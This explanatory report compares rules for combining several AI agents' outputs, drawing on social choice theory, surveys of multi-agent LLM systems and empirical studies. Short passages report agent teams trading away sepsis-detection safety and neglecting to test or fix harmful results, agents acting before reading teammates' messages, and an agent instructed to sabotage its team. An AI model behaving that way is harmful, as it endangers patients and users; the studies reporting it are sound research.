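# Combining the Outputs of Several AI Systems: Dictatorial, Utilitarian and Ranked-Voting Rules Compared

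## What does it mean to combine the answers of several AI systems?

Combining the answers of several AI systems means using a rule to turn their outputs into one decision. Developers need such a rule when they ask several language models the same question, or ask one model several times, and get different answers. The rule might take the most common answer, add up the scores that the models gave each candidate answer, or have another model read all the answers and choose. These rules can produce different decisions from the same outputs, so choosing one is part of designing the system, even if the developer doesn't realize they are making a choice.

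Social choice theory studies such procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as the study of how individual inputs (votes, preferences, judgments) become collective outputs, carried out by building general models and proving theorems about them. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in 18th-century France. The economist Kenneth Arrow founded its modern form in 1951 with *Social Choice and Individual Values*, best known for its theorem that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of plausible conditions.

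### Agents, ballots and rules

An agent here is one AI system, or one run of it, whose output enters the collective decision, so ten runs of the same model count as ten agents. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) formed their test groups this way in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, with ten copies of one large language model (LLM) answering independently. The alternatives are the options or candidate answers among which the group must choose. A multiple-choice test lists them, but for an open question somebody first has to collect the candidate answers and decide which are equivalent.

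A ballot is what one agent reports, which may be a single choice, a ranking of all the alternatives, or a score for each. A profile is the full set of ballots, and an aggregation rule takes a profile and returns a group decision or a group ranking. If agent *i* submits ballot *b<sub>i</sub>*, the profile is (*b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b<sub>n</sub>*) and the rule *f* returns *f*(*b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b<sub>n</sub>*).

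Under this definition, a rule is only a mapping from profiles to decisions, so two programs with entirely different code are the same rule if they return the same decision for every possible profile. Three agents who each vote for one of two alternatives can produce 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 profiles. For each profile, the decision may be the first alternative, the second, or a tie, which makes 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 possible rules. Most of them are absurd, such as the rule that always picks the alternative the majority rejected, but the definition doesn't exclude any of them, so anyone who wants a particular rule needs reasons for it.

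The type of ballot limits which rules are available. Scores without ties imply a ranking, and a ranking implies a first choice, but nobody can recover a ranking from a first choice, or scores from a ranking. Even a full set of scores leaves out most of what led an agent to assign them. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Multi-agent decision making*, that decisions reached by voting or debate cannot do better, on average, than the best decision available to someone who held all the agents' private information. An agent's private information is whatever it has learned from its training data or observations.

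### Three families of rule

Under a dictatorial rule, one agent, the decider, determines the outcome. Formally, the rule is a function that returns one fixed agent's ballot whatever the others report. A similar rule, the random ballot, picks one agent at random and adopts its ballot; Zhao and colleagues call it "blind dictatorial". In most AI systems with a decider, however, the decider reads the other agents' ballots or arguments before it decides. Such an informed dictator fits the formal definition only loosely, because the others may change its answer, although they cannot overrule it.

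A score-based rule, also called utilitarian, adds or averages the numbers given to each alternative and picks the alternative with the highest result. The name comes from the utilitarian idea that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. In range voting, the agents rate every alternative on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10. In other designs, the developers write a payoff function that sets the numbers without input from the agents. Zhao and colleagues use "utilitarian" only for designs with externally set numbers and treat range voting as closely related. This report groups the two together because the arithmetic is the same.

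Ranked (or ordinal) rules use only the order in which agents place the alternatives. Plurality counts first places. The Borda count gives an alternative points for its position on each ballot. With three alternatives, first place earns two points, second earns one and last earns none. Pairwise majority compares the alternatives two at a time, and an alternative that beats every other one is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count adds up points as a score-based rule does, but the agents do not choose them. The gap between an agent's favourite and its runner-up is always one point, whether the agent finds the favourite barely better or vastly better.

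### One profile, three winners

Suppose five agents score three candidate answers, A, B and C, from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent 5 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 23 | 22 | 26 |

If the developers make agent 4 the decider and it sticks to its own ballot, the group's answer is B. Adding the scores gives C, with 26 points against 23 for A and 22 for B.

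Only the order matters for the ranked rules. Agents 1 to 3 rank A over B over C, agent 4 ranks B over A over C, and agent 5 ranks C over B over A. A wins under plurality, with three first places against one each for B and C. A also wins under Borda, with 7 points to 6 for B and 2 for C. In pairwise comparisons, A beats B by three agents to two and C by four to one, so A is also the Condorcet winner.

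The dictatorial result depends entirely on which agent is the dictator. Agents 1, 2 and 3 would each have chosen A, and agent 5 would have chosen C. A random ballot selects A with probability 3/5, and B and C with probability 1/5 each. The score-based result depends on agent 5, whose score of 10 for C outweighs the other agents' mild preferences. Without agent 5, the totals for A, B and C would be 23, 21 and 16, so the score-based rule would choose A, as the ranked rules do. It is easy to construct profiles on which the families of rules agree. The ranked rules all choose A here, but they can disagree with one another on other profiles.

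Which of the three answers the group should give depends on what the numbers stand for, and the table doesn't show that. Agent 5 may have detected something the other four missed, it may be malfunctioning, or it may represent someone for whom A and B would be a disaster.

### Finding an answer and settling a conflict

Combining answers can serve two different purposes. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes both. On one view, voters' preferences are simply their own, and the purpose of voting is to find a compromise that serves their combined welfare. On the other, some alternatives are better than others regardless of what anyone thinks, and each vote is a noisy estimate of that quality. Voting is then a way to infer the truth from these estimates.

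How to test a rule depends on whether the question has a correct answer. If it does, the test is how often the rule finds that answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calls this the epistemic approach and cites the philosopher Joshua Cohen's account of it. In that account, there is a standard of correctness independent of the vote, and ballots express beliefs about that standard, not personal wishes. If there is no correct answer, there is no error rate to measure. The procedural approach instead judges the rule by its own properties, such as whether it treats all voters alike and whether it responds in the right direction when someone changes a vote.

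When the aim is to find the correct answer, assumptions about how agents err can determine which rule to use. Conitzer and Sandholm show this for rules that award points by position. Suppose that one of A, B and C is correct, and that each agent independently returns a ranking with probability proportional to 2<sup>k</sup>, where k is the number of Borda points the ranking gives the correct answer. A given ranking with the correct answer on top is twice as likely as one with it in the middle and four times as likely as one with it at the bottom. Because the agents err independently, their probabilities multiply and the exponents add. For the five agents above, the likelihood of all five rankings together is proportional to 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 if A is correct, 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 if B is, and 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 if C is. If the three answers were equally probable beforehand, the Borda winner,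 A, is now the best guess, with a probability of 128/196, or about 65%.

If we assume a different pattern of errors, another rule may give the best estimate. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that every rule that awards points by position, including plurality, gives the best estimate for some pattern of independent errors, while certain other established rules do so for none. Their argument depends heavily on independence, which is a strong assumption for ten copies of one model. The calculation also leaves out agent 5's score of 10, and using it would require a further assumption about how high scores relate to being right.

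With only two alternatives, majority rule serves both aims. It is the only rule that meets a natural set of procedural conditions, and it is also the most likely to find the correct answer if voters err independently and each is right more often than not. With three or more alternatives, the best rule for one aim may not be the best for the other.

Researchers who study groups of language models mostly assume that the aim is to find the truth. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, treat the whole problem as assigning the correct label to a question. Benchmarks encourage this assumption because they come with answer keys. Zhao and colleagues, who ran their own experiments on multiple-choice tests, concede that groups also make decisions where no answer is objectively right, and they propose a benchmark that would measure how well a decision represents the agents' preferences. Tillmann (2025),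 in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, observes that without a reference answer it is much harder to tell which decision process is better, because no metric is generally accepted.

AI systems do encounter conflicting preferences, usually those of people. When developers train a language model on human ratings of its responses, they commonly treat disagreement among the raters as noise around a shared truth. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the raters hold conflicting values on many questions, so a method meant to estimate a quantity is resolving a dispute without making that visible.

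*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested how three language models each pick one option for a group with conflicting preferences, in cases where two established rules favour different options. When the models were not told which rule to use, they diverged. In one of the experiments, their choices matched one rule 55.6%, 26.9% and 60.9% of the time, and matched the other rule the rest of the time. When they were told which rule to apply, the models found its winner in all 1,500 trials. Leaving the rule unstated therefore meant that the choice of model helped to decide whose preferences prevailed.

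### What builders of language-model systems had chosen by 2024

Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 systems, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, in which several language-model agents work together. They sorted the systems by how each reaches a group decision, as follows:

| Group | Systems | How the decision comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Dictatorial | 23 | An agent in an assigned role decides; in one system a small "oligarchy" does |
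| Plurality | 13 | Consensus (5), most votes (4), the rules of a game (3), a simulated court (1) |
| Utilitarian | 1 | A payoff function |
| No rule, or none specified | 15 | Fixed sequence of steps (5), social simulation (5), decentralised team (3), human judgment (2) |

Of the 37 systems that had a rule, 36 relied on a decider or on some form of plurality. The deciders had names such as leader, judge, critic and planner. Daniel Jarrett and colleagues built the one utilitarian system, in which they trained language models to act as digital representatives of individual people. These figures count designs that researchers published and don't measure how often companies used each rule.

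Under plurality, each agent names only its favourite answer. Zhao and colleagues still class plurality as an ordinal rule, because that vote gives the top of the agent's ranking. Plurality ignores the rest of the ranking and how strongly the agent prefers its favourite. In the five-agent example, agent 1's vote for A by a margin of one point counts the same as agent 5's vote for C by a margin of nine. On this classification, the 13 plurality systems belong to the ranked family but use the least information from the ranking. The survey found no system that used Borda, ranked pairs or any other method that uses the whole ranking.

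The plurality group is somewhat loosely defined, since it includes majority voting, which needs more than half the votes, and consensus, which needs all of them. Those two can fail to produce a decision, whereas plurality fails only in a tie. The five agents above would choose A by majority but would not reach consensus unless at least one agent changed its vote. Tillmann treats consensus as a separate class and notes that it is sometimes unclear whether different papers draw the line between consensus and majority voting in the same place.

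Later work suggests that practice changed slowly. Tillmann reviewed papers up to February 2025 and found that most systems still used majority voting, a judge or consensus. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues still described existing methods as "largely ad-hoc". Software tools had come to support more methods, though. *MALLM* (2025), a framework for experiments with groups of language models, includes approval voting (each agent names every answer it finds acceptable), ranked voting, and cumulative voting (each agent spreads up to 25 points across the proposed solutions). It also includes a judge, which can select one of the agents' solutions or write a new one. A judge that writes its own answer falls outside the definitions given above, because the winning answer was not on anyone's ballot.

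## How does delegation to one decider work?

Forms of delegation differ in how the decider is picked, what it reads before answering and which answers it may return. Labels such as "leader" and "judge" do not specify these details.

### Deciders that pick an existing answer

With a fixed decider, the group is exactly as accurate as that one agent. The other agents' ballots never affect the outcome, so the developer could save money by not running them.

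A random ballot picks the decider by lot, so its accuracy on questions with a correct answer is the average of the agents' accuracies. If three agents are right on 90%, 60% and 60% of questions, a random ballot is right on 70%. Making the first agent the fixed decider would raise this to 90%, but the developer must know which agent is the strongest. Whether that agent should also overrule a vote of all three depends on a formula discussed with the score-based rules.

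An informed dictator reads the other ballots before deciding, so agent 4 in the five-agent example might stay with B or switch to A or C. The choice depends on how the model weighs those ballots, which the design does not determine. If agent 4 always chose the option ranked first on the most ballots, the system would produce the same result as plurality voting. We know who decides in a dictatorial system, but we have to observe the decider's behaviour to learn which rule it follows.

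A router uses the question to choose which model will answer, before any model has done so. It might send chemistry questions to one model and law questions to another. The chosen model is a dictator for that question, but other questions may have different dictators. The rules of social choice theory take only the ballots as input, whereas a router takes the question itself. Routing also saves compute, because only the chosen model has to run.

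A judge chooses an answer after the agents have responded. In the strict form of the design, the judge casts no ballot and must return one of the submitted answers.

A router or strict judge can't be right when every agent is wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions that at least one agent answers correctly. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) measured this limit in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* for teams of four models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge across many subjects, the best single model scored 29.0%, but at least one of the four was right on 47.5% of the questions. A router or judge choosing among those answers could therefore have gained at most 18.5 percentage points over the best single model.

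### A chair that writes a new answer

A chair reads the agents' answers and then writes the reply itself, so the reply can be better than any of those answers. If one agent gets the first half of a proof right and another gets the second half right, the chair can join the two into a correct proof, though it can also introduce an error that none of the agents made.

Standard social choice theory does not cover the chair's answer, which was not on the ballot, because the theory fixes the set of alternatives before anyone votes. A rule may return a ranking that no agent submitted, but it ranks only alternatives that were on the ballot. No ballot therefore records what any agent thinks of the chair's answer.

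Suppose two agents advise a company to hire two people now and a third advises it to wait a year. The chair decides that the company should hire one person now and review the decision in June. All three agents might prefer this to their own proposals, or all three might think it worse than either proposal. One of the mildest conditions in the theory is that the group should not choose an option if every agent prefers the same alternative. Nobody can check whether the chair's decision meets this condition, because the agents never compared it with the other options.

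We could repair this by sending the chair's draft back to the agents and having them compare it with their own answers. The chair then becomes one more proposer, and the agents decide by vote. Counting every possible text as an alternative from the start would be less practical, because no agent could rank them all.

### LLM Council

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, released a small program of this kind in November 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes his description of it as a local web app that looks like ChatGPT but puts each query to several models. According to VentureBeat, it works in three stages:

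1. Four models answer the query in parallel. The default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.
2. Each model reads the others' answers with the names removed and ranks them for accuracy and insight.
3. A "chairman" model, by default Gemini 3, receives the query, the answers and the rankings, and writes the reply.

The second stage produces ranked ballots. A Borda count could turn them into a decision, but LLM Council gives them to the chair, which may follow them, weigh them against its own view or ignore them. The final decision is therefore dictatorial, even though it follows a ranking stage. In the default set-up, the chair also comes from the same family as the model that wrote one of the competing answers. Removing the names in the second stage doesn't prevent the chair from favouring that answer in the third.

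Karpathy's experience shows that the choice between the two stages can matter. When he used the program to read book chapters, the models consistently ranked GPT-5.1 as the most insightful and Claude last, and they often ranked another model's answer above their own. Karpathy found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. If the rankings had been binding, he would often have received the answer he liked less. This is one reader's impression from a weekend project, so it tells us little about how often models and people disagree. The AI search company Perplexity offers a similar commercial product called Model Council.

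### Central control on a fixed budget

LLM Council uses more computing power than any one member would alone, so a better answer from it would not show that the chair had helped. A fairer test holds computing power constant. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* for 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave every design the same tools and prompts, and had the members of each team share the computing power allowed to a single agent.

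In their centralised design, an orchestrator divides up the task, checks the other agents' work and combines it, so it acts as a chair that also assigns the work. In the independent design, the agents work alone and the system joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the decentralised design, the agents debate until they reach consensus. The hybrid design keeps the orchestrator in control but also lets agents send some messages directly to each other. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change when a team replaced it.

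| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
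| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The centralised team clearly beat a single agent only on financial research, where one agent could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator could combine their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to look up a recipe, then move the materials, then craft the object. When the orchestrator split such a task among three agents, two of them did unnecessary work, and the messages used up budget that a single agent would have used for reasoning.

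Kim and colleagues report error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These are *trace-level* estimates, derived from the agents' logs, of how much extra computational work coordination failures cause. They are not ratios of failure rates, because a single agent failed on about 53% of tasks and no team could fail 17 times as often. For *task-level* amplification, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, the researchers give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply roughly 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. Central checking still looks better than no checking, but by a far smaller margin. Once the researchers controlled for other features of the designs, trace-level amplification on its own had no significant relationship with performance.

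The figures also don't support a chair over a vote, because the independent teams never voted. The decentralised teams, which had to agree on an answer, succeeded on 47.7% of tasks on average, against 46.3% for the centralised teams and 46.6% for single agents. The result that held up best in the statistical checks was that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Terminal-Bench doesn't fit that pattern well, but each combination there covered only 20 tasks.

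An orchestrator can only combine what the other agents return, so a developer with one strong model and several weak ones may not get the best results by putting the strong one in charge. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that strong agents under a weak orchestrator outperformed weak agents under a strong one in all three model families.

### Delegating part of the decision

An orchestrator and the agents can share authority. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a parameter, *d*, sets the degree of decentralisation from 0 to 1. At 0, a central controller plans the work, picks the workers and reviews the results. At 1, there is no controller, and whichever agent holds the request decides whether to carry it out, split it or pass it on. At values between 0 and 1, a coordinator breaks the request into pieces and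 sends each piece to the decentralised side with probability *q*. For *d* up to 0.5, the pieces are small and *q* = 2*d*; above 0.5, they are larger and *q* = 2*d* − 1.

The experiments covered 15 settings, ranging from full decentralisation to full central control, with one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and the same five agents throughout. In five of six test conditions, an intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy. The exception was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, on which full decentralisation scored 95.3% and full central control scored 21.7%.

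Peng and colleagues caution that their results don't show that sharing authority works best. In one of the five conditions, the best setting sent every piece to the decentralised side, and in another it sent almost every piece to the central controller. Moving the dial from 0 to 0.0001 hardly changes the division of authority, because it gives a piece only a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaving central control, yet accuracy on the puzzles rose from 21.7% to 75.0%. Most of that gain must come from other changes made at the same moment, chiefly that the coordinator starts breaking the request into pieces and putting the results back together. The best setting is also likely to fall in the middle of the dial by chance, because 13 of the 15 settings lie there.

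### Who answers for the result?

A team with a manager may still have nobody who checks the finished product. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the team had to choose how much to give up on one to get closer to the other.

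Teams gave up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other models. The manager had divided the program into eight parts, and each programmer tended to focus on its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data or to fix a harmful result when they saw one.

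The researchers then tried several ways of assigning responsibility. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling programmers to report concerns to the manager. Naming one programmer as safety lead, who was to check the whole system and could change any file, helped more. Across the models, having a lead raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points and made it more consistent across models.

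A manager who waits for reports decides with little information, because the programmers often never ran the test that would have given them something to report. The safety lead had to investigate directly. In a statistical analysis, the single agent's estimated advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. A Claude model labelled the logs for that analysis, and the researchers had already told it how each run turned out, which may have biased its labels. The pattern was weaker in a second task, a news recommender, where a lead alone helped only some models. All the models came from Anthropic.

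The sepsis team shared one client, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents working for different people who compete for a shared resource. They compared a coordinator, one agent that serves everybody, with a team in which each person has an agent and the agents can exchange messages. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible total value and the team achieved 30%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

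The coordinator did better than the team in all four settings, though its lead was much smaller in some. When four programmers' agents competed to get their fixes into a software release, the Opus 5 coordinator achieved 92% of the possible value and the team achieved 81%. Unlike a team, a coordinator decides alone and receives everyone's requests directly. The comparison by itself can't show which of these differences matters.

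In the computing-budget setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own, to direct the others. This improved the Claude teams at every size, whether the lead had sole control of the jobs or could only give advice. With instructions to rank jobs by value, a led team of four or eight beat the coordinator. In the software setting, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the release manager's order of priority. The teams had lacked a shared view of which jobs mattered most, and a lead was one way to supply it.

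Letting only a lead agent complete the order made little difference in a setting where personal assistants placed group orders and bookings. The researchers reran cases in which a team had overlooked somebody's request. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 47.4% of the reruns when only a lead could complete the order, compared with 45.5% when nothing had changed. An agent often completed the order before reading its messages, and so decided without the others' input. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%.

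### Do teams defer to their most expert member?

In all the designs so far, somebody outside the team appoints the decider. A team might also recognise its best member and follow it without being told to. Pappu and colleagues tested this with exercises from organisational psychology, such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One of the four agents received NASA's reasoning about each item, which made it the expert. The agents discussed the list for four rounds, and a majority vote on their final answers decided the team's ranking.

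The teams did much worse than the expert alone. On the Moon exercise, their error was 79% higher than the expert's when the other members did not know who the expert was, and 82% higher when they did. In another exercise, on choosing a student president, telling them who the expert was helped somewhat, but the team's error was still 74% higher than the expert's. Human groups usually match their expert once they know who it is.

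The transcripts suggest that this happens because agents compromise with the expert instead of deferring. In one discussion, the expert declined to move a portable heater up the list and gave sound reasons, including that spacesuits already regulate temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed moving the heater up part of the way. Teams whose members proposed more compromises had larger errors on two of the three exercises, and teams that deferred more had smaller ones. The gap also widened as teams grew from two agents to eight. These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are small, older models, so newer ones may defer more readily.

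On the five benchmarks, which used stronger models, teams told which member was strongest on each question fell about 4% to 24% short of the score a perfect judge would reach. Pappu and colleagues report this shortfall as 6.3% to 41.1% in their summary, but those figures come from teams that had not been told. The informed teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, scoring 36% on Humanity's Last Exam against its 29%. Teams without this information scored about the same as the best single model on four benchmarks and 10.5 points below it on the fifth, a set of mathematics problems.

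So the stronger models did defer somewhat when they had good reason to. But the researchers could identify the expert for each question only because they had the answer key, and a working system would need a router that could do so without it. Compromise can also help protect a team from a bad member. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's results hardly worsened.

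## How do score-based (utilitarian) rules work, and what do the scores mean?

A score-based rule adds up numbers, which may be payoffs the developers fixed in advance, ratings from the agents, or weights that reflect how often each agent is right. The arithmetic is nearly the same in each case, but a good reason for adding payoffs may not justify adding ratings.

### Payoffs, ratings and weights of evidence

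With a fixed payoff, the developers write a function *u<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) for the value of alternative *a* to agent *i*, or to the person whom agent *i* represents. The rule picks the alternative with the highest

*U*(*a*) = *u*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) + … + *u<sub>n</sub>*(*a*).

Suppose two delivery robots need a joint plan, and the developers score each delivered parcel as 1 and each collision as −5. A plan with 12 parcels and one collision scores 7 and loses to a cautious plan with 8 parcels and no collision. If a collision counted as −3, the first plan would win 9 to 8. Such payoffs were common in multi-agent systems before language models, but Zhao and colleagues object that externally imposed utilities are unstable and arbitrary.

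In range voting, if agent *i* gives alternative *a* the rating *s<sub>i</sub>*(*a*), the rule picks the alternative with the highest

*S*(*a*) = *s*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) + … + *s<sub>n</sub>*(*a*).

Averaging the scores of several judges produces the same winner as adding them if every judge rates every alternative. When some ratings are missing, either method can choose an alternative that every judge considers worse. For example, a harsh judge might give A 6 and B 5, while a lenient judge might give A 9 and B 8. Both prefer A, but if the harsh judge rates only A and the lenient judge rates only B, then B wins by 8 to 6.

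A rule that adds weights of evidence needs only one answer from each agent. It gives agent *i* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and picks the answer with the highest

*W*(*a*) = the sum of *w<sub>i</sub>* over all agents *i* that voted for *a*.

Each agent's weight depends on how reliable it is, and the formula doesn't measure what anybody wants. This version makes sense only if the question has a correct answer. A developer can also use payoffs and ratings to settle a conflict, and then has to decide how one party's gain compares with another's loss.

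### Why a sum needs a common unit

Adding ratings makes sense only if a point from one agent is worth as much as a point from another. Utility functions in economics do not guarantee this, because each represents one person's preferences in arbitrary units. In an example from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Alice's and Bob's utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice that between beer and vodka for Bob.

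In the five-agent example, C won on the raw totals. Adding 3 to all of agent 5's scores would raise every total by 3 and leave the winner unchanged, so the zero point of an agent's scale doesn't matter. Changing the scale's unit, however, can change the winner. If one of agent 5's points counts as λ points from any other agent, the totals become 23 for A, 21 + λ for B and 16 + 10λ for C, and C beats A only if λ is greater than 0.7.

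A common remedy is to rescale each agent's scores so that its lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A score *s* becomes (*s* − min)/(max − min), where min and max are that agent's lowest and highest scores.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1 |

The winner changes from C to A, and C falls from first place to last. Rescaling makes every agent's largest gap equal to 1, so agent 5 can no longer outweigh three agents who put C last.

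### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued for adding utilities without assuming from the start that we should. His argument concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes depend on chance with known probabilities. If a person's preferences between lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose someone ranks A over B over C, and we set A at 1 and C at 0. If that person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.7. We could choose any other values for A and C, as long as A's is higher.

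Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises:

1. Each individual's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms.
2. The group's preferences between lotteries satisfy them too.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility *V* is a weighted sum of the individual utilities *v<sub>i</sub>* plus a constant:

*V* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + … + *a<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>* + *b*.

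*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) also gives a stronger version. If the group must prefer one lottery to another whenever some individual does and nobody has the opposite preference, we can choose weights that are all positive.

The proof starts with the third premise, under which two lotteries must have the same value for the group if each individual's expected utility is the same for both. The group's utility therefore depends only on the individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each individual's expected utility is the average of its utilities for the two, and by the second premise the same is true of the group. A function that always preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Multiplying the utilities together, or looking only at the worst-off individual, would therefore violate one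 of the premises.

The theorem does not determine the weights uniquely. If we double all the numbers in *v*<sub>1</sub>, we can halve *a*<sub>1</sub> and describe the same group preferences. We could choose the units so that every weight is 1, but this would not show that the group treats everyone equally, because the choice of units might hide the inequality. The weights also aren't unique if one individual's utility is a combination of the others'. For ten copies of a model with identical preferences, the theorem determines at most their total weight.

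Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group need not follow the axioms. If two patients need the only dose of a drug, tossing a coin may seem fairer than just giving it to one of them. But under the axioms, a group that is indifferent between the two recipients must also be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing either patient directly. The third premise also becomes doubtful when individuals disagree about probabilities. Two agents might both support a plan because each expects a different result, and at least one of them is wrong. When language models disagree, they usually disagree about facts, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes the probabilities are known.

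### Is the weighted sum utilitarian?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians add up welfare, whereas Harsanyi added up numbers that describe choices between lotteries. Those numbers may rank outcomes in the same order as welfare without being proportional to it.

Suppose two people are cautious about risk, so that the utility describing their choices is the square root of their welfare. Policy A gives one person a welfare of 100 and the other 0, while policy B gives each of them 36. A classical utilitarian would choose policy A because its total welfare is higher, at 100 against 72. Harsanyi's sum with equal weights favours policy B because it adds the square roots, which total 12 under B and 10 under A.

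Weymark added that we don't have to use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If we describe the same preferences by the squares of those utilities, the group's utility is no longer a weighted sum of the individual ones. On this view, the weighted sum results from our choice of numbers and has no ethical significance.

Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by introducing a classical utilitarian who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They ask whether this person could extend the ranking to lotteries while respecting Harsanyi's premises. Under some technical conditions, including enough variety in the individuals' welfare, this is possible only if each person's welfare is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so that the welfare and utility scales differ only in their unit and zero point. In that case, any group that satisfies the premises must maximise a weighted sum of welfare.

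The square-root example shows that resisting this reply can mean overruling a unanimous preference. If the two people could choose between a certain welfare of 36 each and a coin toss that gives both of them either 100 or 0, both would prefer the certain 36, because its square root is 6 and the coin toss has an expected square root of only 5. Someone who maximised expected total welfare would impose the coin toss on both, since its expected total is 100 against 72. We can avoid Fleurbaey and Mongin's conclusion by overruling such unanimous preferences or by rejecting the axioms for the group. They do not claim to have shown that the weights are equal, which they call a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

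In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" were too vague to fix how much larger one difference in welfare was than another. In her view, Harsanyi proposed a way to make a vague quantity precise and did not confuse utility with some other well-defined quantity. Greaves, too, accepts that only a weighted sum follows. The dispute has not ended in agreement. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it rescued Harsanyi's conclusion.

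Even on the reading most favourable to Harsanyi, the theorem does not support adding up ratings from language models. A model that rates an answer 7 out of 10 has not compared any lotteries, so its rating need not be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. A developer could instead ask each model to choose between lotteries, but would have to check that its choices were consistent and would still need to decide how much weight each model gets.

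### What does rescaling assume?

One way to fix the weights is to rescale each individual's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, rescale von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities this way and add them. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding to Harsanyi's premises an impartiality condition for cases in which two individuals have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

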